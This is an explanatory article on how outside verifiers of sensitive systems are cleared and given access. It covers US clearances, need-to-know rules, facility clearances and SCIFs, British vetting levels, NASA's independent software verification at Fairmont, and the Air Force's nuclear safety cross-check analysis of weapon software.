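# Security clearances and accredited facilities for outside verifiers of proprietary systems

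## Clearances, need-to-know, cleared facilities and secure rooms

A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level. Governments rely on clearances when outsiders have to handle state secrets, and they also limit what each cleared person sees and where the work happens. Some of these outsiders are verifiers, people or organizations that examine a system they did not build. For example, someone other than the original team needs to check a missile's guidance program or a reconnaissance satellite's flight software. Owners of commercially valuable systems also have to protect their secrets when outsiders examine those systems, but without the support of the state's secrecy rules. An AI developer, for instance, has to protect its model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone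 who copies them can run the model without the developer.

A verifier usually has to see what the owner most wants to protect. To look for an error in a guidance program's source code, for example, the verifier has to read that code. Testing the program's outputs on chosen inputs will catch some faults, but it will probably miss a branch of code that runs only in conditions the testers never thought of. Deeper access allows a better check but adds one more person who could reveal the secret.

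Engineers call this kind of checking independent verification and validation, or IV&V. NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* sums up verification with the question "Are we building the product right?" and validation with "Are we building the right product?" A landing program could meet every written requirement, and so pass verification, but fail validation because the people who wrote the requirements assumed flat ground.

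NASA takes its definition of "independent" from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body. The definition has technical, managerial and financial parts. Technical independence means that the verifiers use their own expertise to assess the developer's processes and products. Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from the developer runs the effort and chooses which parts of the software to analyse, the methods and schedule, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that an organisation other than the developer controls the verifiers' budget. According to an account from National Academies Press, all three depend on the team's freedom to work "without interference or restraint".

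Security rules fit that last phrase badly because they are designed to restrain. Someone else decides whether the verifier may enter, which documents she gets and which room she reads them in. Her independence depends a good deal on who makes those decisions.

### Clearing one engineer

In a hypothetical case, an engineer works for a fifteen-person firm that checks flight software, and the firm has won a US defence contract to examine a program that the government has classified Secret. The example assumes for now that the firm already has its own clearance. The firm must follow Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which appears in the government's continuously updated online edition as eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020).

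She cannot start the process herself. Her employer first has to determine that access is essential to some task in the classified contract. It then sends a request to a cognizant security agency, the rule's term for the five bodies with authority over industrial security: the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The employer may submit requests only for its own employees and consultants, and only for the smallest number the work needs. The rule expressly forbids using requests to build up a "cache of cleared employees", so a verification firm cannot clear extra people to have them ready for its next contract. It can, however, request a new recruit's investigation before her first day if she has accepted a written offer and will start within 45 days of becoming eligible.

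The applicant next completes Standard Form 86, a long electronic questionnaire about her past. She also gives fingerprints and shows original or certified proof of citizenship. Foreign nationals can rarely get any authorisation, and then only a limited one. The firm's security officer reads the form only to check that it is complete. He may not share its contents within the firm or use them for anything else, so her employer learns the outcome without getting a record of her debts and relatives.

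Government investigators then check what the applicant wrote, in a depth that depends on the clearance level. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, and Secret if the damage would be serious. Top Secret is the level above both. Confidential and Secret clearances require the same tier of investigation, while Top Secret and the special categories above it require a more demanding one. Investigators use automated record checks wherever possible, interview people when the tier or the findings require it, and do not repeat work that an earlier investigation settled, such as confirming a degree. Some agencies may also require a polygraph.

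The decision to grant a clearance is a judgement about risk. ODNI's *SEAD 4* (Security Executive Agent Directive 4), in effect since June 2017, sets common criteria for everyone who needs access to classified information. Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, a law firm's summary, lists thirteen guidelines, including allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances and alcohol. *The Adjudicative Process* (2021), from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles clearances for the Defense Department, describes how officials apply the whole-person concept. They weigh all the reliable information about the applicant, favourable and unfavourable, past and present, and ask whether she is "an acceptable security risk". If nothing adverse has turned up, the agency may let her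 start on temporary eligibility, normally for a year at most, while the investigation continues.

In the clearance process, the government judges whether a verifier can be trusted with secrets. Whoever awards the contract has to assess her skill as a verifier, including whether she can find a bug, because the clearance process does not test it.

After a favourable decision, she must still sign a nondisclosure agreement, usually Standard Form 312, before she can read any classified material. She signs in front of a witness, who signs on the same date. The agreement is between her and the US government; her employer and the company whose software she will examine are not parties to it. If she refuses to sign, her firm must deny her access and report the refusal. Before she sees any classified material, the firm also briefs her on espionage and insider threats, how the classification system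 works, what she must report, and the criminal, civil and administrative penalties for disclosure. She repeats the training every twelve months and is debriefed when she leaves or no longer needs access.

The vetting continues for as long as she stays eligible. Under continuous evaluation, automated record checks between scheduled reinvestigations can reveal an arrest or a bankruptcy early. Her firm must also report adverse information about her. If she later needs access through a different agency, that agency should accept the existing decision, provided the investigation behind it was thorough enough and no significant new information against her has appeared.

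Much the same rules apply to freelance specialists, whom a small firm might well want for a few weeks. For security purposes, a consultant counts as an employee of the hiring firm and may not use classified information away from that firm's premises, except on an authorised classified visit.

### What need-to-know adds

The engineer has the clearance, the signature and the briefing, but she also needs a need-to-know to be an "authorized person" as eCFR defines the term. This is a determination that she requires particular information to perform a task essential to a classified contract. The clearance limits how sensitive the information she reads may be, and need-to-know limits which information she may read within that level. For example, a Secret clearance and a contract to check a missile's guidance software do not entitle her to see the same missile's radar data, even if those are also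 only Secret.

But suppose the guidance program takes the radar data as an input, and she suspects that the fault lies in how the two interact. Under the rule, she cannot decide for herself whether her task now requires the data. An authorised holder of the information decides, and in a verification job that holder may well be the developer whose work she is checking.

Need-to-know is where security practice conflicts most sharply with the definition of independence. It lets the holder of information decide what to hand over, whereas managerial independence requires that the verifier choose what to examine. A developer that has something to hide, or is just short of time, could in principle refuse an inconvenient request on security grounds and appear to be acting properly. The contract is probably the best protection, because need-to-know depends on what it requires. A government customer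 that wants a thorough check can define the verifier's task broadly and overrule the developer in disputes about its scope. If the task is defined narrowly, the verifier would have little basis for challenging a refusal.

Need-to-know protects the owner because no single reader can give away the whole system. But faults in complex systems often arise between components, and a reader who has seen only one component will have trouble finding them.

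A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give access to some categories of material, because a separate granting authority decides on access to each. Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence that concerns or derives from sources, methods or analytical processes. Special access programmes protect other unusually sensitive projects, and Restricted Data covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of nuclear material.

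### Clearing the firm

The engineer's paperwork gives her access only if her employer is cleared too. A facility clearance is the government's decision that a company may have classified information, and it depends first on who owns and runs the company. Keeping classified material on the premises requires a separate approval, as eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* states. A firm whose staff do all their reading at the customer's site may never need that approval.

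The firm, like the engineer, cannot apply for a clearance on its own. Either a government contracting office or a company that already has a clearance must sponsor it, and may do so as early as the bidding stage if bidders need to see classified material. The sponsorship rule allows a cleared developer to sponsor the firm that will check the developer's own work. Even if everyone is honest, a verifier sponsored by the company it examines has a weaker claim to independence than one sponsored by the government.

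The security agency then checks the firm, which must exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful dealing, and need access for a legitimate government purpose. The firm must also keep enough cleared employees to run its own security. Once cleared, it may not advertise its clearance, though it may mention in a job advertisement that the post needs a clearance.

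Certain managers must hold clearances at the same level as the firm's. eCFR's *Procedures* names three posts: a senior management official, who is accountable for the whole operation and cannot delegate that accountability; a facility security officer, who directs the protective measures; and an insider threat official, who runs a programme to spot employees likely to misuse their access. One employee may fill more than one post, which helps small firms. The list of key managers also includes large shareholders and anyone else with influence over the business. For each of them, the agency either requires a clearance or lets the firm exclude the person. To exclude someone, the board passes a formal resolution that the person will have no access to classified information and holds no position from which he could harm classified work. A retired founder who still owns a third of the shares might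 fit that description, but the managing director could not.

Ownership from abroad gets closer attention. The rule's phrase is foreign ownership, control or influence, usually shortened to FOCI, and it applies where a foreign interest has the power to direct the firm's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or damage performance of a classified contract. The firm discloses its foreign ties on Standard Form 328. The agency weighs, among other things, the size and source of the stake, whether a foreign government is behind it, any record of espionage against US targets, and the sensitivity of what the firm would see. A firm under FOCI cannot get a clearance until measures that satisfy the agency are in place. Where the tie is one of ownership, the usual measures depend on how much power the foreign party has:

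| Foreign party's position | Usual measure | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares but has no right to a board seat | The board identifies the shareholder in a resolution, bars it from classified information, and certifies each year that the bar still works | No special limit |
| Has a right to a board seat but no control | Security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director | No limit |
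| Owns or controls the firm | Special security agreement: the owner keeps a minority voice on the board | Top Secret and the special categories generally need a separate finding that access is consistent with US national security interests |
| Owns the firm but gives up its votes | Voting trust or proxy agreement: cleared US citizens, approved by the government, vote the shares | No limit |

Besides share ownership, a firm can come under foreign influence through its loans or through dependence on foreign customers, and the agency may then ask it to refinance or find other income. Firms under the stricter agreements draw up plans to keep their computer networks separate from the foreign owner's, and they generally may not share an address with it. Meeting these requirements could be the hardest part of the process for a small verification business that takes overseas investment or sells most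 of its services abroad.

These ownership checks may soon extend beyond classified work. On 7 May 2026 the Defense Department proposed a rule that would require many contractors and subcontractors on unclassified contracts to disclose their beneficial owners to DCSA and, where necessary, take measures against foreign influence. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) describes the proposal as a fundamental expansion of the existing requirements.

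The contracting office gives a cleared firm a contract security classification specification, which must identify the specific classified elements of the contract that need protection. The firm may advise on the wording, but the government makes the final decision. If a classified contract arrives without a specification, the firm must ask for one. When the contract ends, the firm returns the government's material, although it may keep copies for two years unless the contracting office objects.

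The specification also governs what the verifier writes. Only an authorised government official can make the original decision to classify information, but a contractor who restates classified information in a new document must carry the marking over. If her report explains a fault by describing a Secret algorithm, that part of the report is also Secret. Where the classified portion is small, the rule encourages her to put it in a separate addendum so that the rest can be shared more freely. If she thinks a marking is wrong, her firm can raise it with the contracting office and then make a formal written challenge. A finding she cannot explain without classified detail will still reach only cleared people with a need to know it, and everyone else has to take her conclusion on trust.

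After clearing a firm, the government continues to review it at intervals of the government's choosing, sometimes without notice. The firm also inspects itself at least once a year, and its senior manager certifies the result in writing. A firm that cannot or will not protect classified information loses its clearance. In milder cases, the government can suspend the clearance. The firm then cannot win new classified contracts, but it may finish existing ones if the customer agrees.

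### Approving the room

Places, like people and firms, need approval at the classification level of the material they will hold. A contractor can store much classified material in approved safes, or in a closed area if items are too large to lock away. Reviewers look for security in depth, the eCFR's term for overlapping safeguards such as fences, visitor controls, intrusion alarms, cameras and random night patrols, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces others.

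SCI needs the strictest kind of secure room, the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). Intelligence Community Directive 705, ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), governs these rooms. It holds them all to uniform physical and technical requirements so that one intelligence agency can use a room that another has approved. Under a supporting standard, ODNI's *ICS 705-1*, every element of the intelligence community must apply those requirements in full. ODNI's manual, *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (July 2021), gives the construction details and has a chapter on spaces inside US SCIFs for allied personnel.

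Designers plan a secure room's protections before construction, because security is hard to add to a finished room. They treat the walls, floor and ceiling as a single perimeter that must resist both break-ins and eavesdropping from outside. People enter through a controlled and alarmed door, and staff escort visitors who lack the right access. Phones and other personal electronics usually stay outside, since they could record or transmit. Computers and cables also give off stray signals from which a nearby listener might reconstruct what they are processing, a problem known by the code name TEMPEST. The room has to contain those signals or keep them too weak to be useful.

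If an accrediting official then finds the result good enough, the agency issues a letter of accreditation, which ODNI's *ICS 705-02* defines as a formal statement that the facility has been designed, constructed, inspected and certified for the protection of SCI. The letter gives the date accreditation takes effect and confirms that the room meets the physical, technical and TEMPEST standards. It also lists any approved waivers and details the standards the room does not meet.

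Some entries in the letter affect a verifier's daily work. One states whether the room has open or closed storage, which determines whether she can leave her papers on the desk at night or must lock them in a safe. Another entry covers sound. A room approved only for reading can't be used to discuss a suspected fault with the developer, and a room approved for conversation may still not be approved for a loudspeaker or a video call.

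Accreditation can also end. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-2*, apparently an earlier edition of the same standard, an agency formally notifies the Director of National Intelligence when a room is no longer accredited. The agency may re-accredit the room one time under the original standards, after a new inspection and with updated documents, if less than a year has passed and the owner has kept the room secure at the Secret level since accreditation ended.

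A fifteen-person firm is unlikely to build a SCIF for one contract. Its engineer will more likely use someone else's, perhaps the government's or the developer's. In the developer's SCIF, she works on the developer's computers, and the developer controls access to the room. This protects the developer's system well, but it also gives the developer a fair idea of which files she has opened and how long she spent on them.

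### The British levels

Britain's two main levels for this kind of work are Security Check and Developed Vetting. Under the government's guidance *National security vetting* (2024), Security Check allows regular unsupervised access to SECRET material and is based on checks of criminal, credit and Security Service records. Developed Vetting allows the same access to TOP SECRET material and adds a full review of the applicant's finances, a long interview and enquiries with referees. As in the United States, the applicant needs a sponsor. The sponsoring authority owns the clearance, according to the applicants' guide *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (2024). Vetting officers need enough of a record to check, but the official descriptions of the two levels give no minimum period of residence. Recruiters normally expect five continuous years in the UK for Security Check, according to *Understanding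 SC clearance criteria and what applicants need to know*, from the job board Security Cleared Jobs. The Welsh parliament asks its recruits about three years of residence, though Senedd's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020) adds that a shorter stay is not necessarily a bar. Relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals, according to *Vetting explained* (2025).

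### Classified information and company secrets

Clearances, need-to-know rules, cleared facilities and secure rooms protect the government's secrets. Under the eCFR's definition, information is classified only when officials have determined, under an executive order or the Atomic Energy Act, that national security requires its protection, and have designated it accordingly. A company can produce classified information in the course of government work, but it cannot classify its own source code to keep it from competitors. Controlled unclassified information, the government's lesser category, also excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and did not obtain from the government or create for it.

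Contracts and trade-secret law protect a company's proprietary information. The owner chooses who may see it and requires each of them to sign an agreement with the company. Trade-secret law applies when the information is valuable because it is secret and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A Top Secret clearance gives its holder no right to read a company's source code, though it might reassure the owner about the holder's character.

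The owner of a proprietary system cannot use the government's clearance system for its own purposes. An employer may request a clearance only where access to classified information is essential to a classified contract, so a company with valuable but unclassified software has no grounds to ask the government to investigate its verifiers. The company can run its own background checks and prefer verifiers who already hold clearances from other work. But the agreement those verifiers signed with the government covers classified information, and the company could not enforce it if they leaked the software.

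Many defence systems contain both classified and proprietary information. A contractor's program may include classified performance figures in algorithms that the contractor developed at its own expense and sells to other customers. An engineer who checks the program needs the government's permission to see the figures. She also needs the contractor's permission to see the algorithms, unless the government secured the right to show them to her when it bought the program.

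## NASA's independent software verifiers

NASA started its IV&V programme in 1993 and runs it from the Katherine Johnson Independent Verification and Validation Facility in Fairmont, West Virginia. Analysts there check software for spacecraft that other teams build. Recent examples in NASA's *For West Virginia Engineer, Home Is Where the Heart Is* (2026) include the Orion crew capsule, the Gateway lunar station, the Human Landing System and a craft named Space Reactor-1 Freedom. Private companies write a good deal of this kind of software and consider much of it proprietary.

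According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the analysts ask whether the software will do what it is supposed to do, avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and respond as expected under adverse conditions. The handbook also explains that, if resources allow, their work can cover a project's whole life, from concept, requirements and design to code and tests. Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), a formal agreement defines the services each mission receives. The analysts give their results to the developer, which can then fix the faults, and NASA as the customer can also question the analysts directly. One engineer, Fletcher Newell, found more than 70 issues in Gateway and later Space Reactor-1 Freedom in less than a year.

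Several parts of NASA have authority over the programme. Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland handles its staffing, according to a staff memo in *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026) from NASA Watch, an independent news site. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance has had the power to remove the programme's director. NASA Watch reports that Bryan O'Connor, then in that post, arrived unexpectedly one December and removed the director, Butch Caffall, the same day. The programme's money comes through a budget line called Agency Technical Authority, so a mission manager who dislikes a finding probably cannot cut the analysts' funding. The separation between verifiers and project managers is weaker at Goddard, which manages spacecraft projects of its own.

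NASA's leaders and the White House can still cut the whole programme. Beard reported in the *Dominion Post*, a West Virginia newspaper, that the president's 2026 budget request would reduce the programme's funding from $43.3 million to $13.8 million.

For most of the programme's history, contractors seem to have done the bulk of the work. An undated NASA notice, written when the original building was nearly twenty years old, listed about 44 civil servants and 170 contractor staff. Millennium Engineering and Integration, a Virginia company, has held the main contract since May 2022. SpaceNews reported the contract's maximum value as about $170 million over five years. The company's analysts may work at Fairmont, in the company's offices or wherever a task order specifies, so NASA has to control access to its networks as well as its buildings.

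### The ordinary route to a badge and an account

As with a clearance, a new contractor analyst cannot apply for access herself. Her employer's security officer or programme manager sends NASA a formal letter naming the staff who need it, according to NASA's *Personal Identity Verification* (2015). At Fairmont, the contracting officer's representative, the NASA official who oversees the contract's technical and financial side, then sponsors her. Under NASA's *Contract Management* (2023), the representative is also responsible for sending details of the contract and the company to Goddard's security office.

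Anyone who needs regular access to NASA's buildings or computers for more than 179 days in a year must have a federal identity card, known as a PIV (personal identity verification) card. NASA's *Identity and Credential Management* (2016), which the agency revised in August 2024, sets out the steps:

1. A requester enters the analyst's name, date of birth, address, Social Security number and position in NASA's identity system.
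2. The sponsor reviews the risk level of her position and decides whether she needs the card.
3. A NASA official called the authorizer searches federal databases for an earlier investigation that would serve. If there is none, the analyst receives an invitation to complete an online investigation form.
4. She appears in person with two original identity documents, at least one of them a federal or state photo ID. An enrolment official takes her fingerprints and a photograph, for which she may not smile, and she signs an agreement covering her use of the card.
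5. The authorizer reviews the fingerprint results, or the earlier investigation, and decides whether she may have a card.
6. NASA prints the card and encodes it with her biometric data.
7. She collects it in person, and NASA releases it only after confirming that the biometric data on the card match her.

A verifier can get her NASA card and work before her background investigation is finished, as long as the FBI fingerprint check is complete and the request for the investigation has been submitted. Temporary workers face a lighter check, which must include at least a favourable name search in the National Crime Information Center, the FBI's database of criminal records. Visitor badges cover stays of under 30 days, and each NASA centre decides whether a visitor needs an escort based on the risk.

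A new employee needs more than the card to get a working computer. NASA's *For IV&V Employees* requires her to enrol for the card before she can take the compulsory cybersecurity training. On-site staff must also attend an orientation with the IT department before they can use their workstations. She can then request email and any other accounts she needs through the Identity Management and Account Exchange, or IdMAX. A NASA filing describes IdMAX as the agency's only system for managing identity, credentials and access for civil servants, contractors and affiliates. A single record therefore links the person NASA investigated to her card and accounts.

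Older forms from Fairmont give an idea of how the programme controlled access to individual rooms and connections. A January 2008 form had employers specify each new worker's badge type and any special keys, network room access and remote connection (NASA, 2008). NASA's *In-Processing Procedure* asked employers to finish the paperwork at least ten business days before the worker arrived, and it also applied to people who would only log in remotely. Under NASA's *Employee Processing*, staff also filed a form when they changed contracts and another on their last day.

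### Matching the investigation to the position

NASA decides how thoroughly to investigate an analyst based on the job she will do. Three directives are relevant. NASA's directives list gives an expiry date of 12 December 2028 for the general security directive, NPR 1600.1A, and August 2029 for the directive on identity cards. NPR 1600.3A, which covers personnel security and contains the risk levels, had an expiry date of 3 August 2025. A January 2025 copy of the list in NASA Watch's *Someone Is Trying To Erase NASA's DEIA Directives* (2025) gives the same dates. A commercial standards catalogue describes NASA's *Personnel Security* (2020), which is NPR 1600.3A, as active and most current, but that does not establish that NASA renewed it after August 2025.

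The rules on risk levels below come from chapter 2 of that directive, which an anonymous blog reposted as *Opm Position Designation Record Tool* (2021). NASA gives each position a risk rating, based on the harm someone could do to the agency's work or the public's trust in it, and a sensitivity rating, based on the harm they could do to national security. Each rating has a minimum level of investigation, and the more demanding one applies.

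| Rating of the position | Minimum investigation |
|---|---|
| Low-risk and non-sensitive | Tier 1 |
| Moderate-risk | Tier 2 |
| Non-critical sensitive | Tier 3 |
| High-risk | Tier 4 |
| Critical-sensitive or special-sensitive | Tier 5 |

Tier 3 investigations are used for Confidential and Secret clearances, and Tier 5 investigations for Top Secret. Tiers 2 and 4 are for "public trust" positions, whose holders can do serious damage without seeing classified information.

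For contract work, a representative of the responsible NASA programme office, typically the project manager or the contracting officer's representative, sets the ratings in consultation with NASA's security office and IT security managers. The contract's statement of work records the ratings. If an analyst's duties span two levels, the higher one applies. The developer of the spacecraft software she checks has no formal part in this decision. This supports her independence, because the developer cannot keep an awkward analyst away by rating her position as too sensitive for her.

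An undated NASA form lists features that make a position high-risk, including "significant involvement" in life-critical or mission-critical systems and privileged access to essential IT systems. Orion's flight software is life-critical, but it is less clear how a verifier's involvement should count, because she reads the code and reports on it while the developer makes any changes. An official worried mainly about sabotage might rate her lower than the programmers, but one worried about theft would have little reason to, because she may read as much of the code as they do.

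If the investigation turns up something serious, NASA interviews the verifier and gives her a chance to explain or refute it. NASA must give specific written reasons for a refusal. She can respond and then appeal to a panel of three NASA civil servants, exactly one of whom must normally be a security professional. NASA may reopen the question if new information appears.

The directive allows non-citizens, including permanent residents, to hold low-risk and moderate-risk positions at NASA, but not normally high-risk ones. Anyone who has lived in the United States for less than three years is ineligible for both the investigation and the position. Under the 2015 instructions, a foreign national also needed approval through a separate NASA system before the agency would begin processing a card. People who work for an international partner can receive a card only if a signed international agreement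 is in effect.

If NASA rates a position reviewing crewed spacecraft software as high-risk, it will normally exclude foreign verifiers, even permanent residents who have lived in the United States for decades. This applies even though none of the material is classified.

### Analysts who need a clearance

A Tier 4 investigation does not entitle an analyst to see classified information. She also needs a clearance, and if she is a contractor, her company needs a facility clearance. NASA treats this as an addition to the ordinary process. Its contract procedure for Fairmont refers to the contract's classification specification (DD Form 254) "if the contract has one".

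The contracting officer's representative handles parts of the clearance process for contractor staff and must make sure that someone reviews the DD 254 and updates it as necessary. The representative does this with the project managers concerned, the programme's Special Security Officer and Goddard's Protective Services Division. Until 2018 the representative reviewed the form every year. NASA dropped the fixed interval because Goddard already did an annual review and because contracts often changed between reviews, for example when a new task order arrived. An analyst may have difficulty showing her need-to-know if the new task is missing from the form.

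Special Security Officers usually manage sensitive compartmented information, which is intelligence material that requires separate approval to access. Requests for access at NASA headquarters began with the local security office, according to NASA's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Program Management Process* (2002), and headquarters had its own Special Security Office. Fairmont's contract procedure used to name a custodian for a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which suggests that the programme once had such a secure room. In 2023 NASA replaced that reference with the Special Security Officer and noted that the custodian's role no longer existed at Fairmont.

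NASA does not publish the detailed steps of its clearance procedure. The programme's index of procedures, *IV&V IMS System Level Procedures and Work Instructions*, has a downloadable procedure for ordinary physical and electronic access but marks the clearance procedure for internal use only.

### Access to a developer's own material

Passing this vetting does not by itself permit an analyst to read a spacecraft company's source code. If she works for a contractor, her employer normally has to reach an agreement with the company that owns the code.

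This requirement comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's general purchasing rules. A contractor that gains access to another company's proprietary information must agree with that company to protect the information from unauthorised use or disclosure and to use it only for the purpose for which the company supplied it. The government's contracting officer must obtain a copy of the agreement and check that the parties have properly executed it.

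In its proposed rule *Contractor Access to Confidential Information*, NASA asked whether this system of agreements between companies was still workable. The number of agreements had been manageable because NASA contracts had rarely required one company to see another's confidential information. That number grows quickly when such access becomes routine. A verification firm that examines software from a prime contractor and nine subcontractors could need ten agreements, and a second verification firm on the same project would need ten more.

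The agreements also give a developer a way to slow the work without refusing access. If its lawyers spend two months on the wording, the design moves on while the analysts wait, and faults in requirements generally become more expensive to fix once programmers have written code around them. NASA can reduce the problem by settling the verifiers' access in the development contract, when it is choosing between bidders and has the most bargaining power. Later, it may have to negotiate with the only company able to finish the spacecraft.

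It is hard to tell how often companies limit or delay the Fairmont analysts' access to their material. The NASA procedures and notices discussed here describe no such case, on a commercial crew vehicle or any other project. Documents of this kind would not normally record such a dispute, however, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that access runs smoothly.

### Contractors become civil servants

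In 2026 NASA began to replace contractor posts at Fairmont with government jobs. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, had told staff on 6 February that restoring the agency's core competencies was essential to mission success. On 5 May Goddard's acting director announced that the centre would begin the change with the IV&V facility. NASA advertised the vacancies rather than transferring contractors automatically, and filled them through direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual federal hiring steps.

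The new civil servants took their oath on 10 August. NASA's announcement gives the number hired as 51, but it also describes Newell and 48 colleagues being sworn in that day. Newell had worked at the facility as a contractor since early 2025. If the old count of 44 civil servants was still roughly right, the hiring more than doubled the government staff. Contractors may well remain for some time, since Millennium's five-year contract runs until spring 2027.

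Wes Deadrick, the programme's director, said the hiring would help it continue to provide "independent expertise and mission assurance". That seems plausible for software that private companies write, because the analysts no longer work for a firm that might want business from those companies or worry about its next NASA contract. It is less clear for software that NASA writes itself, because the analysts and developers now have the same employer. The analysts' independence then depends more on the programme's separate management and budget, but NASA's leaders and the White House control that budget, as the proposed cut for 2026 shows.

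The move should make access to proprietary material simpler. The requirement for company-to-company agreements applies to contractors, and federal law already makes it a crime for government employees to disclose, without authorisation, trade secrets they learn at work. Developers may still ask for further assurances, but they would be dealing directly with the government rather than with a possible competitor.

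The vetting changes less because the duties determine the investigation tier. An analyst who does the same job should need the same investigation, and NASA can accept her earlier one if it meets the standard. NASA must now judge her suitability for government employment rather than her fitness as a contractor employee. Its human resources office now rates the position, in coordination with her supervisor and the security office. An analyst who does classified work still needs her own clearance, but she no longer depends on a private employer's facility clearance or ownership.

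Non-citizens probably lose the most. A permanent resident could hold a moderate-risk contractor post under the ordinary rules, but NASA needs a special legal authority to appoint her to the civil service. For one such authority, NASA's *NPR 3300.1C* requires approval from both the agency's administrator and the federal Office of Personnel Management.

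## Independent checks of US nuclear weapon software

NASA's analysts at Fairmont look mainly for honest mistakes. The US Air Force also wants its verifiers to look for sabotage in the software of its nuclear weapon systems. A programmer might plant code that arms a weapon without an order, and the analyst who should find it might be working with him. To guard against both dangers, the Air Force uses Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), in which an organisation separate from the developer examines software that could affect the arming, launch or release of a nuclear weapon.

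The main rules are in a public manual, the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), last amended in August 2022. The manual applies the Defense Department's standards for nuclear weapons, which require protection against both deliberate unauthorised launches and accidental ones. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that more than 80 specialists, including some from industry, met for three days in June 2025 to rewrite the manual. Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025) said the new edition would be published later that year, but the Air Force's publications site still carried the old one in July 2026.

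### Which software needs the check

The manual's rules centre on critical signals, which are commands or data that help ready a nuclear weapon for use, such as a launch command, or make it safe again. The program office, which buys and maintains the weapon system for the Air Force, must trace each signal from the person who gives the order to the part of the weapon that acts on it. It must also list every component along the way and the effect each could have.

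A component needs a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA) if it can start, alter or validate a critical signal. Software that shares memory with such a component also needs one, whatever its function, because a fault in it could corrupt the critical code. A converter that passes on an encrypted signal, and can neither read nor usefully change it, can have a less rigorous check. The Air Force Safety Center decides which of three checks applies.

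| Check | Typical software | Who does it | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis | Starts, alters or validates a critical signal | Independent organisation | Errors and sabotage |
| Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation | Carries targeting data, or tests weapon components | Independent organisation | Errors |
| Nuclear Safety Regression Testing | An update that leaves the nuclear code alone but might affect it | The developer, or another body the program office names | Side effects of the update |

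If the National Security Agency or the Department of Energy has produced and qualified software for its own equipment, the Air Force accepts it without repeating that work, as long as the software runs under identical conditions.

The Air Force can also certify a checking program instead of the program that produces the data. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Software Procedures* (2026) gives an example from missile targeting. A program called MERGER, which has no nuclear certification, builds the database for the launch facilities, and a certified program called QUICK then verifies the data.

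### Choosing the verifier

The program office chooses the organisation that carries out the NSCCA, which for missile software is a contractor. The Safety Center must approve the choice and agree that the verifier is independent in the technical, managerial and financial senses that NASA also uses. This approval matters because the program office wants its weapon delivered and might be tempted to choose a lenient verifier. The verifier and the developer cannot belong to the same company. If both are government bodies, their chains of command may meet only at the head of a major command or agency.

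Everyone on the NSCCA team signs a nondisclosure agreement that protects the team's own requirements, procedures and methods, whereas a verifier's agreement usually protects the developer's secrets. The team may not share its test plans with the developer, and its fault reports should leave out anything that would let the developer work out how the team found the fault. A saboteur who knew the tests could write code that passed them. The secrecy probably also makes it harder for an honest programmer to understand what went wrong.

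For the same reason, the developer must wait three years, or the length of the latest software release cycle if that is longer, before hiring a former member of the verification team to work on the same program. The former member may take a job elsewhere in the developer's company during that time. The U.S. Air Force manual has no matching restriction on programmers who move from the developer to the verifier. That looks like a gap, because a programmer who had planted malicious code would have a strong motive to join the team looking for it.

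### Looking for code that should not be there

The team begins with the safety requirements for the weapon system. It turns them into high-level objectives, breaks those into detailed requirements, and writes procedures to test each one. It records how the items at each stage correspond so that the Safety Center can see whether anything was left out. The Safety Center must approve the plan before the team carries it out.

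The team has to write its own procedures for finding sabotage before the program office may show it the developer's procedures. Otherwise, a saboteur at the developer could use those procedures to steer the analysts away from the sabotage.

The analysts then have to show that the software performs its authorised functions when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else". The last part is by far the hardest. Analytic Design Laboratories, in an undated proposal to build software tools for NSCCA, gave the example of a missile that must not launch without authorisation codes. Testers can enter the correct codes and confirm that the launch sequence starts, but ordinary testing cannot show that no other sequence of inputs will start it. Engineers conventionally call such negative requirements untestable. The company is right about this limit, though it had a reason to stress it because it had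 tools to sell.

The manual makes the problem easier by limiting how developers write the code. They must not leave unused code in a program or let a program modify its own instructions. The program also must not contain, in directly usable form, the signal pattern that prearms the weapon. It may assemble the pattern only after an operator acts. A hidden command would therefore have to get the pattern from somewhere else, so analysts have fewer routes to examine.

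Analysts must evaluate the source code itself, not just its documentation. They run the finished software with data that represent real operations, on production-equivalent hardware or a demonstrably equivalent simulation. The program office must give them enough information to reach a definite conclusion. If they see a possible danger in how the software interacts with a neighbouring program, they can request that program too. When the developer modifies certified software, the NSCCA team must analyse every component that connects to it. These rules make it less likely that need-to-know limits will hide a fault in how two components interact.

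In the last step, the analysts themselves compile the source code they have reviewed and compare the result, bit for bit, with the finished program the developer delivered. That program is a file of machine instructions that people cannot easily read. If someone at the developer added instructions after the review, the two files should differ.

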